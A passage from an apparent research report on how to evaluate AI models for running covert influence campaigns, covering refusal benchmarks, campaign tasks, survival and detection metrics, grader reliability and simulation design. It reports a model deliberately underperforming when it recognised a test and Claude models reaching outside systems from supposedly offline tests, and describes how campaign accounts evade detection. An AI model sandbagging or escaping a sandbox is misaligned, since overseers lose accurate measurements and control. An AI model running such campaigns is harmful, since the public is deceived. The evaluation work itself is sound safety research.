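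The weekly update makes it hard for a developer to train a model on the answers. Quelle and colleagues also say the benchmark cannot become saturated in the conventional sense. The scores could still bunch near the top if most models learned to refuse this kind of request, even when the claims were new.

The benchmark measures propensity, which can be a very poor guide to capability. Opus 5 seldom complied, yet its helpful-only version earned most of the points in both of Anthropic's campaign scenarios. Ministral 3B complied 88% of the time, but a model that small would probably lose track of a campaign within days. Evaluators should run the refusal test on the version the public can use.

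### Six tasks taken from real campaigns

The documented campaigns suggest six goals that an evaluator could set for a model. Real operators had to pursue each one, and several did so badly.

| Goal | Case that makes it realistic | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|
| Keep personas consistent for weeks | An influence-for-hire service kept records on more than 100 personas | Each persona's history, opinions and style stay stable and distinct |
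| Recover from removals | Spamouflage replaced its accounts but seldom found an audience | Authentic engagement returns, as well as accounts |
| Adapt to a changed objective | A reviewer at the Internet Research Agency told staff to criticize Hillary Clinton more | The posts serve the new aim without a sudden change of character |
| Win authentic engagement | The "International Burke Institute" spent about $6,400 on advertising and had about 200 followers | Real people respond, and not only to object |
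| Persuade outsiders to carry the message | Operators of "Bogus Bylines" placed articles with real editors | Outsiders who know nothing of the campaign accept its material |
| Report progress accurately | A dashboard in Malaysia claimed millions of views that nobody could verify | The model's reports match the test's logs |

Researchers already have tools for part of the first task. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes PersonaGym, which places a model in varied situations and gives it a PersonaScore for how well it keeps to an assigned identity. A campaign also needs its personas to stay different from one another. To test this, graders could try to match unlabeled posts from the first and last weeks to the personas' biographies. If they matched the early posts well but the late ones badly, the personas would have drifted or merged.

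The fifth task is easy to overlook because it may leave no trace in a platform's data. Operators can also use people's reputations without permission. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that the Burke Institute listed real experts who had never agreed to appear, including some at the Council. Instead of deceiving real editors, evaluators could more safely ask volunteer editors to review pitches from both the model and working freelancers, and compare how many of each they accept.

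Reporting should be on the list because it is an ordinary part of the work. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes internal reporting in both campaigns the company exposed in October 2026.

### Measuring survival, engagement and cost

Counting the accounts left at the end of a test can mislead, because accounts start at different times and an operator may retire some on purpose. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients join a trial late or leave it early. They use the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which here gives the share of accounts that survive to week *t*:

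S(t) = Π [1 − d(i) / n(i)]

The product runs over every week *i* up to *t*. In week *i*, the platform removes d(i) of the n(i) accounts that were active at the start of the week.

Suppose a model starts with 50 accounts and the platform removes 10 in the first week. The model then retires 10 others, leaving 30, and the platform removes 6 of those in the second week. Survival is (1 − 10/50) × (1 − 6/30), or 64%. Dividing the 24 remaining accounts by the original 50 would give 48%, which wrongly counts the retired accounts as removed by the platform.

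The estimate assumes that the retired accounts were no more likely to be removed than the rest. A model that abandons accounts just before the platform would have removed them will look better than it is. Evaluators should also report a pessimistic figure that counts every retirement as a removal. They should treat a shadowbanned account as removed too, since nobody else can see its posts.

The next measure is authentic engagement per account:

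e = R / A

R is the number of authentic replies, shares and follows, and A is the number of accounts the operator obtained. A includes accounts that failed, because the operator spent money and effort on them too. IntelEye, for example, bought 10,000 accounts and got about 1,000 to work. If those had drawn 5,000 authentic responses, the average would be 5 per working account but only 0.5 per account bought. Graders should record hostile replies separately, because the real people who answered the A2Z accounts did so only to disagree.

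The cost of keeping an account online for a week combines the operator's spending with the platform's success at removing accounts:

c = (cost of accounts + computing + wages) / W

W is the total number of weeks that accounts stayed active and visible, summed over all accounts. Suppose an operator spends $100 on 100 accounts, $400 on computing and $300 on wages, and the accounts last four weeks on average. The operator has spent $800 for 400 account-weeks, or $2 per account-week. Doubling the price of accounts would raise this cost only to $2.25, while cutting their average life to one week would raise it to $8 if other spending stayed the same. In this example, faster removal raises the operator's cost far more than higher account prices do. But a model can also lower c by leaving accounts almost idle, so c is hard to interpret without e.

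Even together, these measures would underestimate a campaign that depends on a few close relationships. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* proposes a framework to cover what the Breakout Scale misses, including individual conversations between people and AI, and integration into communities. An evaluation might measure the conversations by the share of contacts who still reply after a month, and integration by the number of established members who invite a persona into a group or defend it in an argument.

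The same proposal covers "information inherent to models", which seems to include campaigns that try to influence what chatbots say. Quelle and colleagues mention a possible case, the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which published over 3.6 million articles on some 150 domains in 2024. Some researchers think its purpose was to get into AI training data. For such a campaign, evaluators would need to check whether chatbots repeat its claims instead of measuring human engagement. Any new scale should also be reliable enough that two investigators who rate a campaign independently from the same evidence reach the same result. The Breakout Scale has an advantage here because platforms and communities are fairly easy to count.

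### Measuring detection

A detector can find more campaign accounts simply by accusing more people, so results are comparable only at the same false positive rate. Detection at a fixed rate α is

D(α) = share of campaign accounts with a suspicion score above τ(α)

where τ(α) is the score that only a share α of genuine accounts exceeds. An evaluator might choose 0.1% and report D for each week of the campaign, to show how early the detector finds the accounts.

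Demonstrating a rate that low requires a large sample of genuine accounts. If a detector flags none of *n* genuine accounts, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The Telegram study's 195 real channels therefore could not have established a rate below about 1.5%. Supporting a claim of 0.1% takes at least 3,000 genuine accounts, even if the detector flags none of them.

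### Measuring the human share of the work

A campaign can stay under the 10% limit on human oversight in Anthropic's higher tier when oversight is measured in steps, but exceed it when oversight is measured in hours. Suppose people make 12 decisions in a campaign of 200 steps, and those decisions take 60 of the 400 hours worked. Their share is 6% of the steps but 15% of the hours.

The human share can also change for reasons unrelated to autonomy, whether it is measured in steps or hours. If the software logged every post as a separate step, the 200 steps might become 2,000 and the human share would fall to 0.6%. The model worked for 340 of the 400 hours, and a model twice as fast would need only 170. The human share of hours would then rise to 60/230, or 26%, although people had done the same work.

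A sounder measure compares the people's hours with what the job would have taken without the model:

h = human hours with the model / human hours for the same result without it

If a team of people needs 1,000 hours to match the campaign, then h is 6%, regardless of how fast the model runs or how the software counts steps. Calculating h this way requires a human team to compare with and some agreement on what counts as the same result.

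If setting the political aim counts as oversight, an operator working for a client can never reach zero oversight. Some decisions matter far more than others, so an evaluator should publish the list of human decisions next to the percentage.

### Human teams and older tools

Records of past campaigns cannot replace a human team as the baseline for an evaluation, because output per person depends on which staff are counted. Williams and colleagues report that an Internet Research Agency team of 400 produced almost 1,000 pieces of content a week in 2016, or about 2.5 per person. Dividing a similar output by the American unit's 80 or so employees gives roughly a dozen per person. A model would look about five times as productive against the first baseline as against the second.

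Biosecurity researchers have a better design. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) summarizes a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic was the only one of seven AI companies for which the institute listed such a trial.

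For influence campaigns, two groups are too few. A useful trial would give the same budget and several weeks to people without AI, people with older tools, people with the new model, and the new model alone. The uplift that matters most for a release decision is

U = result with the new model − result with older tools

The group without AI would provide the denominator for h and a baseline for measuring how much AI adds overall. Testing the model alone would show whether it still needs people. Volunteers should not practice on real elections, so the trial would need an invented country and a closed platform.

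### Repeated runs

Eight runs with 100 accounts each may look like 800 observations, but accounts in one campaign share a plan and often a fate. If ρ is the correlation between accounts in the same run and *m* is the number of accounts per run, the effective sample is

N = (runs × m) / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

With a modest correlation of 0.1, the 800 accounts provide about as much information as 73 independent ones. The simplest remedy is to calculate one result per run and report the range across runs. Quelle and colleagues handle a similar problem with confidence intervals that allow for related responses.

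### An independent detection team

The people who look for the model's accounts should not be the people who built the test. The searchers should receive the accounts mixed with real ones, without knowing how many there are, and some of the datasets should contain no campaign, because a team that knows a campaign is present can keep lowering its standard of proof until it finds one.

The team should also record how suspicious the accounts looked, including any it failed to detect. In the simulations by Orlando and colleagues, better-organized agents formed denser and more clustered networks and amplified posts more nearly in unison. If a model's accounts stayed just under the detector's threshold on these measures, a small improvement in detection might expose them.

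### Checking the graders

Human experts cannot read every post in dozens of long campaigns, so a model has to do much of the grading. InfoOps Bench's grader, a model from Mistral, agreed with human labels 92.3% of the time on whether a response complied, but only 84.6% of the time on exactly how harmful it was.

Even with the higher figure, the safest models' compliance rates are uncertain. If the grader mistook 7.7% of refusals for compliance, a model that always refused would appear to comply 7.7% of the time, close to Haiku 4.5's 9.0%. The grader's error rate on refusals is probably lower, because Claude Opus 4.8 scored near 3%. Publishing separate error rates for refusals and compliant answers would resolve this uncertainty.

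Campaign rubrics are harder to grade because many criteria call for judgment, such as whether a persona is convincing. Two experienced investigators should first score a sample independently. If they often disagree on a criterion, it is too vague for a model to grade. Graders should not know whether a person or a model produced the work, and using a grader model from a different developer than the tested model would reduce the risk that the grader favors its own style.

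### Models that recognize a test

A capable model may recognize that a simulated platform with invented users is a test, which could raise or lower its score. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Meta's Muse Spark named its testers in its reasoning and deliberately underperformed to protect its chances of deployment. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that a model may comply more readily with harmful requests if it sees no real consequences. A test could therefore understate a model's capability and overstate its willingness to comply.

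Models' recognition that they are being tested seems to be a growing problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's behavioral audits, in which reviewers look at a model's internal activity as well as its answers. The reviewers connected recognition of the test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema found little or no estimate of how much the model's behavior changed. The audits were also separate from the influence campaign test, where the share could be higher or lower.

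*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* offers a way to measure the change. It finds the internal activity linked to test awareness in open-weight models, then strengthens or weakens it and observes what happens. Applied to a simulated campaign, the check would be

g = score with awareness weakened − score with awareness strengthened

A large positive g would suggest that the model holds back when it detects a possible test. Interfering with a model's internal activity can also make it worse at everything, so evaluators would need to alter some unrelated activity by the same amount for comparison. Outsiders cannot run this check on a closed model without the developer's help. They could still compare scores on more and less realistic versions of the same campaign, though the versions might also differ in difficulty.

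### Simulation, volunteers or live platforms

Closed simulation suits the tasks that involve takedowns, changed objectives and harmful aims, because evaluators can repeat them easily without exposing the public to propaganda. But the simulation must actually be isolated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models reached outside systems because supposedly offline tests were connected to the internet by mistake. In an influence test, the same mistake could expose the public to a working campaign.

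Consenting volunteers are much better than simulated users for measuring authentic engagement and trust. They could use a realistic social media app for several weeks, knowing that some accounts may be fake but not which ones or what they are promoting. The researchers would pay them for using the app, let them scroll past whatever they liked, and explain everything at the end. The warning would make some participants more suspicious than ordinary users, so the results might understate a campaign's success. This bias is acceptable because the alternative is to deceive people who have not consented, as the Reddit researchers did.

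A panel would struggle to detect small changes in belief. To have an 80% chance of finding an effect of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people. The single open conversation in the eight-week experiment moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, which takes about 120 people per group to detect. The covert chatbot's 0.034 takes about 13,600. Adjusting for people's starting opinions would help considerably. If opinions before and after had a correlation of 0.8, the second number would fall to about 4,900, which is still a lot of people to keep in a mock social network for weeks. Most panels should therefore concentrate on who replies, who follows and who trusts a persona, and leave small shifts in opinion to larger and simpler experiments.

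Live testing is justified only for questions about the platform, which researchers can study with harmless posts, as the NATO team did. A platform could avoid live posts altogether by running its detectors on a recording of a simulated campaign. But the simulated accounts would have no real devices, connections or login histories.

The best way to test those signals is to create harmless live accounts with the platform's permission. The accounts would post nothing political, contact nobody and carry a hidden label so the platform can delete them afterwards. Only a few people at the platform should know when the test begins, because a detection team that expects fake accounts will look harder for them than usual.
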